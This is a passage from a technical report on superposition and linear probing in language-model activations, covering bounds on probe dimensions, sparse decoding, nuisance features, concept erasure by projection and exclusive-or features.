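For one nuisance, this share is 32/4,096, or 0.8%, in a subspace of 32 dimensions, the number of location functions that Modell interpreted in Llama 2-7b. But with 100 nuisances active at value 1, the expected squared length of their combined projection is 100 × 32/4,096, or 0.78. Its typical length is about 0.88, close to the length of the vector that a concept with value 1 contributes. In a one-dimensional subspace, the typical length is 0.156, as before.

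This makes the subspace less pure, though the concept is no harder to read because a probe can still use the best direction within the subspace. Suppose, in the idealised layer with 100 active features, that a classifier is used to detect one particular nuisance from only the r dimensions of a concept subspace. The nuisance's squared length in the subspace and the variance of the other features along any one axis are both proportional to 1/d, so d cancels out and the classifier's performance depends only on r/100. Its AUC is about 0.53 for r = 1, hardly better than guessing. It rises to about 0.65 for r = 32 and about 0.92 for r = 400, even though 400 dimensions are less than a tenth of the space.

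A larger subspace can therefore reveal other concepts even if they have no special link to the concept it was built for. To show that a subspace mixes two concepts more than expected by chance, a researcher would need to compare it with random subspaces of the same size.

### When a low linear score hides a readable feature

In the worked case, a threshold turned a probe with an R² of 0.04 into a good detector. Outputting 1 for readings above 0.67 and 0 otherwise gives an estimate of the feature's value with an R² of about 0.97. The threshold adds a nonlinear step but doesn't change the probe direction.

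The smallest example of this effect is the earlier pair of features that share one dimension, h = f_1 − f_2, each independently 1 with probability p. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), and the covariance between f_1 and h is p(1 − p). The R² of the best linear probe for f_1 is the squared correlation,

[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2.

The same holds for f_2, so the two probes together use up the budget of one dimension. Making the features rarer does not reduce the error relative to the variance of f_1. The best linear estimate of f_1 is h/2 + p. If p is small, this is roughly ½ when only the first feature is active and −½ when only the second is, although the correct values are 1 and 0. These errors become less frequent as the features become rarer, but the variance of f_1 shrinks at the same rate.

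A ReLU read-out, as before, is wrong only with probability p², so its R² is

1 − p²/[p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.947 for p = 0.05 and 0.999 for p = 0.001, and it exceeds the linear limit of ½ whenever p is below one third. As Shi and colleagues conclude, a low linear probe score does not show that a feature is absent from the activations. Even the linear reading can detect a feature well here. For p = 0.05, h has an AUC of 0.976 for the first feature, though its R² is only ½.

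Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found the same contrast in much larger artificial layers. They mixed up to 10,000 sparse features into fewer dimensions and trained linear probes to predict the features' true values. With 10,000 features, the average correlation between the probes' readings and those values was below 0.1. With 500 features or fewer, a linear probe could still tell with about 83% accuracy whether a particular feature was above 0.5. That feature was active in every test input and above 0.5 in half of them.

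They also tested a nonlinear method that searches, for each input, for a small set of active features whose directions add up to nearly the observed activation vector. When they supplied the true directions, the average correlation stayed at 0.95 or higher at every size they tested, so the activations still contained the values that the linear probes failed to recover. When the method had to learn the directions from data, the correlation fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features.

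The true directions in a language model are unknown, so they have to be learned. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, the version with learned directions averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for linear probes on the raw activations. The categories in these tasks, such as professions, news topics and languages, are common in the test data, so the tasks do not measure how well either method recovers the value of a rare feature.

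## How many dimensions linear probes need to read every feature

In the worked example's layer of 100,000 features, a probe with a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flagged about 0.07% of the inputs that lacked its feature. Across all 100,000 probes, that is about 70 false positives on a typical input. Reading every feature correctly at once therefore takes more dimensions than reading one feature well on average. The number of extra dimensions depends on whether the probes must be correct on every possible input or only on nearly all of them.

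### Every feature on every input

Garg and colleagues study the more demanding version, which asks for the smallest d at which linear probes can read all m features at once, each to within ε, on every input with at most k active features. Feature values again lie between −1 and 1. They prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough and that on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, with constants that depend on ε. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with d when k is fixed, but doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

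The proof that k² log m is enough uses each feature's representation direction as its probe. If all the directions have length 1 and no two overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features together add at most k × ε/k = ε to any reading. The coin-toss vectors described earlier meet this condition when

d > 4k² ln(m)/ε².

For an ε of 0.5, five active features require overlaps below 0.1, and ten require overlaps below 0.05. In 4,096 dimensions, the earlier calculation gave 28,000 directions for the first limit and 13 for the second.

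Better directions, or probes that differ from them, might avoid this cost. To show that they cannot avoid most of it, put the inner products b_i·a_j into an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is again at most d. A rough argument then shows where k² comes from. For any square matrix, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most the rank times the sum of all the squared entries. Scale each row so that its diagonal entry is 1. The sum of the squared entries must then be at least m²/d, so when m is much larger than d, a typical off-diagonal entry has a size of at least about 1/√d. An input can activate the features with the largest entries in a row, with signs that all push the reading the same way. That shifts the reading by about k/√d, and keeping the shift below ε requires about k²/ε² dimensions. The exact form of this bound, for m − 1 ≥ (k − 1)² and ε ≤ 1,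 is

d ≥ m / (1 + (m − 1)ε²/(k − 1)²).

Garg and colleagues obtain the extra logarithmic factor from a sharper fact about rank. As *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) notes, an m × m matrix with ones on the diagonal and no other entry larger than 1/m has full rank. Alon proved in 2003 that the rank remains large under a weaker condition. If the off-diagonal entries of an n × n matrix of this kind are all smaller than η, where η lies between 1/√n and 1/2, the rank is at least a constant times

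ln(n) / (η² ln(1/η)).

With η of about ε/k, a matrix of lower rank must contain an off-diagonal entry larger than ε/k. One such entry is not enough, because the proof needs k of them in the same row, all with the same sign. So Garg and colleagues apply Alon's bound to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. If d is too small, each group contains a pair in which one feature interferes with the other's probe by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then gives a minimum number of such pairs overall, which is large enough that some row must contain 2k large entries. At least k of these share a sign, and an input that activates those k features makes the probe's reading wrong by more than ε.

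### Searching for a sparse explanation

A decoder that isn't restricted to fixed probes needs far fewer dimensions. One such decoder uses the search mentioned earlier for a few active features whose directions add up to h. With more features than dimensions, infinitely many sets of values reproduce h exactly, so basis pursuit picks the set whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Garg and colleagues cite results from compressed sensing showing that, for suitable directions, basis pursuit exactly recovers every input with at most k active features, using on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. Random directions are suitable with high probability. The dependence on k is linear because the decoder accounts for the whole vector at once, so any part of h that it assigns to one feature no longer disturbs its estimate of another.

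Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare sparse search with linear reading for a million features, 100 of them active at once. Sparse search needs about 920 dimensions and linear reading needs about 20,000. A typical hidden size of 4,096 falls between the two.

These figures come from k ln(m/k) and (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) with the unknown constants set to 1. If the constant for sparse search were 5, it would need about 4,600 dimensions, and 4,096 would be too few. The linear figure also relies on a lower bound that Garg and colleagues state only for ε above √5·k^(3/2)/√m. They consider this restriction minor because they mainly have in mind k of order log m. In this example the limit is about 2.2, but always answering zero never gives an error above 1, so their theorem implies nothing useful about these numbers.

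The cruder bound above has no unknown constant. For a million features, with 100 active and an ε of 0.5, it requires at least 37,700 dimensions. So 4,096 dimensions are indeed too few for linear probes under this demanding criterion, but 20,000 would be too few as well.

### Nearly every input

Vompa proves that a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough for linear probes, which seems to contradict the k² bound. As in the worked layer, the directions are independent random unit vectors, and each feature's own direction is its probe. Choose a set of k active features and their values, without looking at the directions. The interference with any one reading then has a variance of at most k/d, and the chance that it reaches ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/(2k)). Adding up this chance over all m probes shows that every reading is accurate with probability at least 1 − δ if

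d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

Vompa also allows for noise by reserving part of the tolerance for it. Reserving half leaves ε/2 for interference, which makes the required d four times as large.

The results differ in whether the active features are chosen before or after the directions. In Vompa's theorem they are chosen before, so the overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √(k/d). Garg and colleagues require one set of directions to work for every choice, including an input picked afterwards so that its overlaps add up instead of cancelling. In that case, k overlaps of size 1/√d total k/√d. Keeping the total below ε takes about k/ε² dimensions in Vompa's theorem and k²/ε² under Garg and colleagues' requirement, apart from logarithmic factors.

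Extending Vompa's argument to every input brings back the k² factor. The logarithm of the number of possible sets of k features is about k ln(m/k). Allowing for a failure on any of these sets adds this amount to the logarithm in the formula, and the formula multiplies that logarithm by k, which produces the k².

The next table applies the bounds to a million features with 100 active, using an ε of 0.5 wherever a tolerance applies. The last three rows are this report's own calculations from the bounds above.

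| What has to work | Dimensions | Meaning of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse search, every input | 920 | Order of magnitude, constant set to 1 |
| Linear probes, every input | 20,000 | Order of magnitude, constant set to 1 |
| Linear probes, every input | 37,700 | Necessary, whatever the directions |
| Linear probes, every input, random directions | 885,000 | Sufficient |
| Linear probes, active features chosen in advance, 99% probability | 15,300 | Sufficient |

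According to the table, the demanding guarantee needs somewhere between 37,700 and 885,000 dimensions. The upper figure is close to one dimension per feature. Even the guarantee in the last row needs more than 4,096 dimensions, because a million readings must all be right at once.

A trained network has one fixed set of directions, so a probability over random draws has to be converted into a statement about how a single draw performs across inputs. Suppose the failure probability is at most 1% for every set of active features, and the distribution of inputs doesn't depend on the directions. Then at least 90% of the draws produce a layer that fails on at most 10% of inputs. Nearly all of the layers may still fail on some inputs.

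### Adding a threshold or an activation function

Detecting whether a feature is present doesn't require knowing its value to within ε. Garg and colleagues therefore consider features that are either 0 or 1, and give each probe its own threshold, which the reading must exceed exactly when the feature is active. They obtain the same lower bound on the number of dimensions, of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). Adding a constant to the reading and applying an increasing activation function doesn't lower this bound. Both steps preserve the order of the readings, so if a threshold separates the outputs, another threshold separates the original readings.

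The constants are different for thresholded probes. For a million features with 100 active, the rough argument gives a minimum of about 9,700 dimensions for thresholded probes that never make a mistake, compared with 37,700 for probes that read values between −1 and 1 to within 0.5.

This is consistent with the large gain from a ReLU for two features stored in opposite directions, because that gain was an average. A guarantee for every input must also cover the rare case in which both features are active and cancel.

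*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives exact constants for a related task, in which a layer must detect every pair of active features. The feature directions are random, and each input has k randomly chosen features set to 1. The probe for features i and j is a_i + a_j, so its readings centre on 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two are active, and the obvious threshold is 1.5. When log k is much smaller than log m, the required dimensions are the following multiples of k log m.

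| Requirement | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of errors per input tends to zero | 16 | 4 |
| The probability of any error tends to zero | 8 | 2 |

Moving the threshold closer to 2 helps because pairs with one active feature are far more common than pairs with two, and the move reduces errors on the more common kind. The two rows differ because pairs share features. If interference makes one inactive feature look active, many of the pairs that contain it can fail on the same input. Such inputs are rare, but each adds many errors to the average. All four requirements are of order k log m, but replacing their constants with 1 could make an estimate wrong by a factor of up to 16. The constants get closer together as k grows, and when log k is about as large as log m, all four requirements are the same to leading order.

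### Inputs that no decoder can separate

A more powerful decoder can't recover a difference that the activation vector doesn't contain. The three directions at 120 degrees sum to zero, so when all three features are active with equal values, the activation vector is the same as when none are active. Shi and colleagues add that the resulting error has no upper limit, because those values can be arbitrarily large.

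Whether this matters depends on which inputs can occur. Suppose first that values are never negative. The ReLU read-out is exact when only one feature is active, but when two features each have value 1, it gives 0.5 for both. With two active features, a search for the sparsest explanation still finds the right values. The vector h stops determining the values only when all three features can be active. If values can also be negative, h can fail to determine them with only two active features, because features 1 and 2 with value 1 give the same vector as feature 3 with value −1.

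Two inputs with at most k active features each can differ in at most 2k features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that all such inputs remain distinguishable exactly when every set of 2k or fewer feature directions is linearly independent. Wide angles between pairs of directions don't guarantee this. The three directions at 120 degrees are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, yet they are linearly dependent.

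Directions can also come so close to cancelling that a little noise hides the difference. Compressed sensing therefore usually assumes the restricted isometry property. Under this property, the squared length of any combination of up to 2k unit directions must be within a fixed percentage of the sum of its squared feature values. The three directions violate it as badly as possible, because one combination of them has length zero even though its squared feature values sum to 3.

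### What a probe's user can expect

A layer that met the k² condition would allow probes that work even on texts chosen to mislead them, provided that at most k features are active and nothing else disturbs the activations. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and many more features than that, the rough bound implies that this guarantee fails at ε = 0.5 once more than about 33 features with values between −1 and 1 can be active together. For thresholded probes on features that are 0 or 1, the limit is about 65.

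Beyond these limits, linear probes must misread at least one feature on at least one input, but the theorems don't show which feature. A concept with its own dimension still has an exact probe, no matter how many features share the other dimensions. The k² bound is therefore a reason not to infer from good probes for a few hundred concepts that every concept in the layer is equally readable, but it gives no reason to expect a particular sentiment probe to fail.

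Vompa's theorem fits the usual use of probes better, since most texts are not written to fool a probe. A user with a single probe also doesn't need the factor of m inside the logarithm. With 100 active features, an ε of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, about 4,200 dimensions are enough for one reading. But the theorem assumes that the directions don't depend on which features occur together, and training makes them depend on it. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues kept apart the features that occur together, which would reduce interference below the random level. The SCAN models clustered command words by role, which would increase the interference between them. Vompa calls the link between the theorem and language models speculative.

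The guarantees also depend on k and on the range of feature values, and neither is known for a language model. Features such as tense are active in almost every sentence, so k may be much larger than we would guess from rare topics alone. Weak features also require more dimensions. A threshold can reliably separate a feature with an active value of 0.1 from an absent one only if ε is about 0.05 or less. The required dimensions grow as 1/ε², so an ε of 0.05 takes 100 times as many dimensions as an ε of 0.5.

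Vompa found signs of such uneven values in the language model Qwen3-4B, where a few autoencoder latents had extremely large activations. When Vompa replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from 32 latents, an ordinary one-step encoder raised the model's loss by 0.100. An encoder that repeatedly found and subtracted the largest contribution raised it by only 0.041. Another method, also iterative but adjusting all its estimates together, raised it by 0.132 after 16 rounds. Sparse search can recover more than a single linear reading in a real model, but its success depends on how the feature values are distributed and on knowing the feature directions. The compressed-sensing guarantee assumes these directions are known, but researchers have to estimate them.

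## Correlated nuisance features and combinations the probe has not seen

The results so far describe the best possible probes, but a researcher's fitted probe may be worse. Suppose a sentiment probe does well in testing and then misclassifies many reviews in a new collection. The training sample may have been too small to identify the right direction. Its positive texts may have been mostly about sport, so the probe learned to respond to sport. Or there may be no direction that measures sentiment without interference from other features. Only the third problem involves superposition, but all three can produce the same accuracy score.

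### Telling the causes of error apart

The causes differ in how they respond to three remedies.

| Cause | More texts of the same kind | Concept and nuisances vary independently | A more expressive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Error shrinks | Little change | Error usually grows |
| Correlation in the training set | Error remains | Error disappears | Error remains |
| Interference | Error remains | Error remains | Error can shrink |

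A least-squares probe has d weights to estimate. If the activations are roughly normally distributed and the number of training texts, n, is larger than d, its expected error on new texts is about n/(n − d) times that of the best linear probe. With 4,096 dimensions, the expected error is about twice the minimum with 8,200 texts and within 10% of it with about 45,000. Penalizing large probe weights can reduce the number of texts needed. Discarding texts to balance the sample leaves fewer for training, and a more expressive probe has more weights to estimate.

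A probe trained on correlated features learns to use the nuisance feature because doing so reduces its error on the training data. Suppose that sentiment and sport have orthogonal directions and a variance of 1, and that each reading contains noise with variance 0.25. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8, the best linear probe gives the sentiment reading a weight of 0.66 and the sport reading a weight of 0.22. Its mean squared error is 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the best probe that ignores sport. On texts where sentiment and sport are uncorrelated, the first probe's error rises to 0.28, while the second's stays at 0.20. Training on more texts with the original correlation doesn't fix this, because the learned weights only get closer to 0.66 and 0.22. A more expressive probe can also exploit the correlation.

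Interference comes from the feature directions, so a larger or better balanced sample does not remove it. A nonlinear read-out can sometimes remove it, as the ReLU did for two rare features in opposite directions.

A researcher can check whether the probe's error still falls as she adds texts, then retrain the probe on data in which the concept and the nuisances vary independently, and finally compare linear and nonlinear probes on those data. However, she can balance only the nuisances she has thought of, and a nonlinear probe may do better even without interference if the concept itself has a curved or otherwise nonlinear representation.

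### Why a probe uses nuisances it does not need

In the sentiment example, sport helped the probe because the sentiment reading was noisy. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe may use a nuisance feature even when doing so cannot improve its accuracy. Their block setting, described earlier, has no interference, and the concept's block alone classifies every training text correctly.

The proof concerns the max-margin classifier. A linear classifier's boundary is the set of points where its score is zero, and its margin is the distance from that boundary to the nearest training point. The max-margin classifier makes this distance as large as possible. The result is also relevant to logistic regression, a common way to train probes, which approaches the max-margin direction if the data is perfectly separable and training continues indefinitely.

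Let w be the best probe that uses only the concept's block. Scale it so that its score, multiplied by the text's label of +1 or −1, is 1 for the nearest texts and more than 1 for all others. The remaining assumption is that some direction in the nuisance block also classifies those nearest texts correctly. For activations centred on zero, the argument has five steps.

1. Choose a unit vector e in the nuisance block whose score has the right sign for every nearest text.
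2. Tilt the probe by a small angle θ, giving cos θ · w + sin θ · |w| e. The tilted probe has the same length as w, so a higher score means a greater distance from the boundary.
3. For a nearest text, the concept's contribution falls from 1 to cos θ, a loss of about θ²/2. The nuisance adds an amount proportional to θ, which exceeds the loss if θ is small enough.
4. All the other texts started above 1, so a small enough tilt leaves them above 1, even where the nuisance has the wrong sign.
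5. Every text now scores above 1, so the tilted probe has a wider margin. The max-margin probe must therefore use the nuisance block.

Four texts in two dimensions illustrate this. The first coordinate is gender, the concept, and the second is profession, the nuisance. The clean probe is (1, 0), which uses only the gender coordinate.

| Gender label | Gender coordinate | Profession coordinate | Distance from clean boundary | Distance with probe (0.71, 0.71) |
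|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| +1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify every training text correctly, but the tilted one has a margin of 1.41 instead of 1, and no other direction has a larger margin. The max-margin probe therefore gives gender and profession equal weight. On a new text at (1, −2), it outputs −0.71 and gets the gender wrong, although the text's gender coordinate is as far from zero as that of some training texts.

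The probe depends on the texts nearest the clean boundary, where profession always agrees with gender. Adding a single text at (1, −1) with label +1 breaks that agreement and makes the clean probe optimal again. Repeating the four original texts, even a million times, would not change the probe. The labels are already balanced, since each gender label occurs equally often with positive and negative profession coordinates. Balanced data therefore fix this problem only if the texts nearest the boundary are balanced too.

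Chance can produce the same agreement. If the concept has one continuous coordinate, a single text will usually lie closest to the clean boundary. Unless that text's nuisance coordinates are all zero, they provide a direction that classifies it correctly. A max-margin probe trained on a small sample can therefore use a nuisance feature that is unrelated to the concept in the wider population.

### Removing a concept by repeated projection

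A tilted probe does more harm when researchers use it to delete a concept. In iterative null-space projection, they fit a probe, remove every activation vector's component along the probe direction, and repeat until no probe can detect the concept. They hope that a classifier for the main task, here predicting profession, can then no longer use gender.

Removing the direction (0.71, 0.71) from the four texts changes the profession coordinate from p to (p − g)/2, where g is the gender coordinate. Two people with p = 1, one with g = 2 and the other with g = −2, then have profession coordinates of −0.5 and 1.5. A profession classifier that used to treat them alike now puts them on opposite sides of its boundary. Removing the only remaining direction as well would reduce every vector to zero.

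Kumar and colleagues prove both effects in general. When the probe uses both blocks, the first projection mixes them, and later projections cannot undo the mixing because a projection has no inverse. Each further projection shortens the activation vectors if its direction is not a weighted sum of earlier directions and the vectors have some component along it. Enough projections can therefore destroy all the information.

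The experiments mainly used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on three real datasets, and summed word vectors on a synthetic one. In one dataset, the main task was to detect whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words. The main-task classifiers were first trained on texts that all had the same value of the concept, so they had no reason to use it. A harmless removal method would have left their accuracy unchanged, but on the contradiction task, repeated projection reduced it to the level of guessing whenever the probes' training data contained any correlation between the main-task and concept labels. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%.

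On the synthetic dataset, accuracy eventually fell to 50% even without correlation, though more slowly. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because with labels that agreed 80% of the time, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when main-task accuracy first dropped, more than before the removal began.

These results undermined the popular inference that a model must have used a concept if deleting it lowers the model's accuracy. They also show that a probe's failure alone is not evidence of superposition. The probe still responds to a nuisance feature and fails on new texts, even though the proof assumes perfectly separate blocks and the two-dimensional example has as many dimensions as features.

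### Nuisances that the training texts leave out

Better training texts would fix the gender probe, but they may not completely fix a probe when representation directions overlap. A probe that is perfect in training can also fail without any correlation between features. The earlier example, with sentiment along (1, 0), sport along (0.6, 0.8) and past tense along (0, 1), shows how. Here the three features vary independently, with equal variance and no noise. The table gives each probe's mean squared error as a share of the variance of sentiment.

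| Probe | Sport varies, tense is fixed | Sport and tense both vary |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.75), best if tense is fixed | 0 | 0.56 |
| (0.82, −0.24), best if both vary | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0), sentiment's own direction | 0.36 | 0.36 |

As before, training on texts that all have the same tense produces the probe in the top row. On texts of mixed tense, that probe does worse than sentiment's own direction, which cancels nothing. Retraining on mixed texts reduces the error from 0.56 to 0.18. The choice of training texts caused the difference of 0.38, and the remaining 0.18 is interference that no linear probe can avoid. If the three directions had been orthogonal, cancelling sport would not have required tilting the probe, and sentiment's own direction would have been exact on both kinds of text.

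In a large layer with random directions, the tilt usually does less harm. If a probe exactly cancels t nuisances in a layer with d dimensions, the average squared interference from each of the others grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − t/d). With 4,096 dimensions, this factor is 1.01 for 50 cancelled nuisances, 2 for 2,000 and about 7 for 3,500. A probe trained on a narrow dataset has only a few nuisances to cancel, so it responds to new ones about as much as the concept's own direction does. Its high training score is misleading because it reflects only those few nuisances.

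### Familiar features in new combinations

A probe can also fail when every feature appeared in training but the combination did not. Barin-Pacela and colleagues begin with three features in a plane. Training inputs contain features 1 and 2, or features 2 and 3, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Test inputs contain features 1 and 3. The task is to tell whether feature 1 is above one half.

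Suppose that the directions are 120 degrees apart and that a_1 is twice as long as the other two. A probe that cancels feature 2 then gives

b·h = f_1 − 0.5 f_3.

With a threshold of one half, this probe makes no mistakes in training. When features 1 and 2 are active, feature 3 is zero. When features 2 and 3 are active, feature 3 only pushes the reading further below the threshold, where it should be. In the test inputs, feature 3 can also push the reading below the threshold when feature 1 is above one half, and the probe misses half of those cases. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The general formula that Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive gives the same result for these angles.

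The activation vector still contains the answer, because each pair of features fills its own wedge of the plane and the three wedges do not overlap. A read-out can identify the wedge and then apply the linear probe that is exact there. A sparse search on each input does this even when the combination is new.

In the larger artificial layers described earlier, whenever feature 1 was active in training, all the other active features came from the first half of the list. In the test set, the features active alongside feature 1 came from the second half. On combinations like those in training, most methods were accurate once the layer had enough dimensions, though autoencoders were somewhat less accurate. On new combinations, sparse search with the true directions reached about 97% accuracy at every size. With up to 500 features, sparse search with learned directions reached 92%, compared with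 83% for a linear probe. With more features, it learned the directions poorly and was less accurate than the linear probe. Autoencoders had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size.

In training, feature 1 is positively correlated with half of the nuisances and never occurs with the others, so correlation alone might explain the linear probe's errors. The sparse search with true directions helps to rule this out. A logistic classifier trained on its estimates for the same correlated inputs still reached 97% on new combinations. Correlation therefore has a limited effect on accuracy when the read-out separates the features first. The linear probe's much larger drop in accuracy depends on the features being mixed in the activations.

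For familiar combinations, estimates from sparse search with the true directions have a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true feature values, as mentioned earlier. For new combinations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.83.

More data helped only some methods. In a test with 100 features, 10 active at once, in 47 dimensions, the correlation for sparse search with learned directions rose from about 0.5 with 100 training inputs to 0.98 with 1,000. Two kinds of autoencoder levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, and a third got worse. With 1,000 inputs or more, sparse search classified 88% of new combinations correctly and the linear probe 68%. The autoencoders did worse than the linear probe.

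Adding a layer to the autoencoder's encoder in the three-feature example did not solve the problem either. The autoencoder reconstructed the familiar pairs almost perfectly but treated inputs with the new pair as if they contained a familiar one. A more expressive read-out can therefore remove interference on the combinations it was trained on and still fail on others. Sparse search avoids this because it has a built-in assumption that few features are active and does not need to learn which ones occur together.

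Sparse search needs good directions. Replacing an autoencoder's encoder with a sparse search over the autoencoder's own directions hardly improved its estimates, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues identify the learned directions as the main obstacle.

They also tested autoencoders and a second language model on the eight text-classification tasks mentioned earlier. The table gives average accuracies, using the corrected figures for Gemma-2-2B.

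| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Sparse search with learned directions | 92.4% | 95.8% |

On Gemma-2-2B, sparse search beat the autoencoder on all eight tasks and the linear probe on six, but its average advantage over the linear probe was only about 0.2 percentage points for either model. These tests contain only combinations seen in training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds particular combinations of concepts in natural text, so no one has yet shown the large failures from their artificial layers in a language model.

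### Exclusive-or features

Under the additive model, a linear probe cannot read some properties of an input, however many dimensions the layer has. One example is the exclusive-or of two yes-or-no features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. If each feature only adds its own direction to the activations, the four combinations form the corners of a parallelogram, with the two "true" cases at opposite corners. No straight line separates those two from the others, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, which is 75% accuracy if all four are equally common.

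Yet in informal experiments on LLaMA-2-13B, linear probes recovered exclusive-ors almost perfectly. The inputs were short statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". A probe on a middle layer could detect whether a statement began with "Alice:" or was negated, but not both, although the model has no obvious use for this fact. The effect was weaker in two other models. In one, a preliminary test with names and the sentiment of product reviews reached at most 75% accuracy. In the other, Pythia-70M, accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer.

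One suggested explanation is interference between the computations of the two features. If some attention heads or neurons help to write both features, they may contribute less to each when both are present. The activation vector then contains an extra term:

h = f_A a_A + f_B a_B + f_A f_B v + …,

where v is a small but systematic difference. For features that are 0 or 1, the exclusive-or equals f_A + f_B − 2 f_A f_B. A linear probe can read it if it can read all three terms separately. This kind of interference breaks the additive model, unlike interference in a probe's reading, which occurs even when features add perfectly. The random networks of Hänni and colleagues, in which a linear read-out can estimate whether two inputs are both active, confirm that a product term can arise without any purpose.

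Alternatively, the model may compute some combinations because they help it predict text. Negation, for example, reverses the meaning of a statement, so combining it with other features could be useful. The available evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. In LLaMA-2-13B, the name and negation lay along two of the three directions in which the activations varied most, whereas the exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth onward. A weak by-product and a combination of little use would both look like this. Shuffling the model's weights removed the effect, which suggests that training matters, although small random networks can also make exclusive-ors readable if their inputs are redundant.

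No model can make every combination of features readable by linear probes. A set of N features has 2^N subsets, and a probe could be trained on each subset to detect whether an odd number of its features are true. A theorem by Forster implies that linear probes can do this for every subset only if the model has at least 2^(N/2) dimensions. For 25 features, that is about 5,800 dimensions, more than the 5,120 in LLaMA-2-13B.

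A readable exclusive-or, whatever its origin, can mislead a probe on new data. Suppose a probe for feature A is trained only on texts without feature B. On these texts, the exclusive-or of A and B always equals A, so the probe learns to use both. When B is present, the exclusive-or is the opposite of A and pushes the probe toward the wrong answer. Suppose also that A and the exclusive-or have orthogonal directions, and that the exclusive-or's signal is s times as strong as A's. A probe along the difference between the average activations of texts with and without A separates the two classes by an amount proportional to 1 + s² in training and 1 − s² on texts that contain B.

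The separation shrinks by about a sixth if s is 0.3 and disappears if s is 1. Many weak exclusive-ors can reduce the separation as much as one strong one. For example, it also disappears if 100 features, all absent from the training texts and present in the new ones, each form an exclusive-or with A of strength 0.1.

If exclusive-ors are by-products, most are probably weak, and a probe is mainly at risk when many nuisances change together. If the model computes some of them for a purpose, those may be nearly as strong as ordinary features, and a change in one nuisance could break the probe. In both cases, the remedy is for B to be present in about half of the training texts and to vary independently of A, which makes the exclusive-or uncorrelated with A. This failure doesn't require superposition either, since the directions in the calculation are orthogonal.

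In LLaMA-2-13B, how well a probe generalized depended on the nuisance feature. Probes for whether a statement was true worked well on statements beginning with "Bob:" after training only on ones beginning with "Alice:", but probes trained only on statements without a negation generalized less well to negated ones.

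## How separate concept subspaces are when measured

To test whether two concepts occupy separate subspaces of a trained network, a researcher has to estimate those subspaces from labelled examples, and the result depends heavily on the estimation method. Naowarat and colleagues compared five estimators on four concepts, using the three-way data split described earlier.

- Logistic regression uses the weight vectors of an ordinary linear classifier.
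- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the directions in which classes differ most, relative to the variation within each class.
- The centroid method uses the space that the classes' average vectors span.
- The covariance method uses the covariances between the activations and the class labels.
- LEACE uses the same covariances, but first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.

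Logistic regression and LDA produce probe directions. The centroid and covariance methods estimate representation directions, because the average activation moves along them from one class to another. A short calculation shows that LEACE combines the two approaches, reading the concept with LDA's probe directions and deleting the directions that the covariance method finds. An invertible linear change of the inputs does not affect what a linear classifier can achieve, so LEACE should match LDA on retention and purity, and the covariance method on leakage and erasure damage. In the measurements, it matches them to within 0.3 percentage points for all four concepts.

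### Gender and profession in BERT

The first two concepts, gender and the 28 professions, come from the BERT experiment on short biographies described earlier. The table gives every result as a percentage accuracy. Low accuracy in the fifth column means high purity, and high accuracy in the last column means little erasure damage.

| Subspace | Estimator | Concept, inside | Concept, after removal | Other concept, inside | Other concept, after removal |
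|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 30.0 | 74.5 |
| | LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 30.0 | 74.7 |
| | Centroid | 99.2 | 58.2 | 31.7 | 69.5 |
| | Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 30.0 | 73.5 |
| | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 30.0 | 73.5 |
| | Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 30.0 | 74.7 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 86.5 | 99.2 |
| | LDA | 76.0 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 99.2 |
| | Centroid | 72.2 | 29.8 | 99.2 | 85.2 |
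| | Covariance | 72.0 | 30.0 | 99.2 | 84.8 |
| | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 73.4 | 84.9 |
| | Random | 53.4 | 74.3 | 95.4 | 99.1 |

On the full activations, classifiers reach 99.1% accuracy for gender and 74.7% for profession, compared with 53.5% and 30.0% from always guessing the most common class. Measured against these figures, LEACE's gender subspace is close to ideal on all four measures. Its profession subspace looks worse, because a classifier can predict gender from it with 73.4% accuracy.

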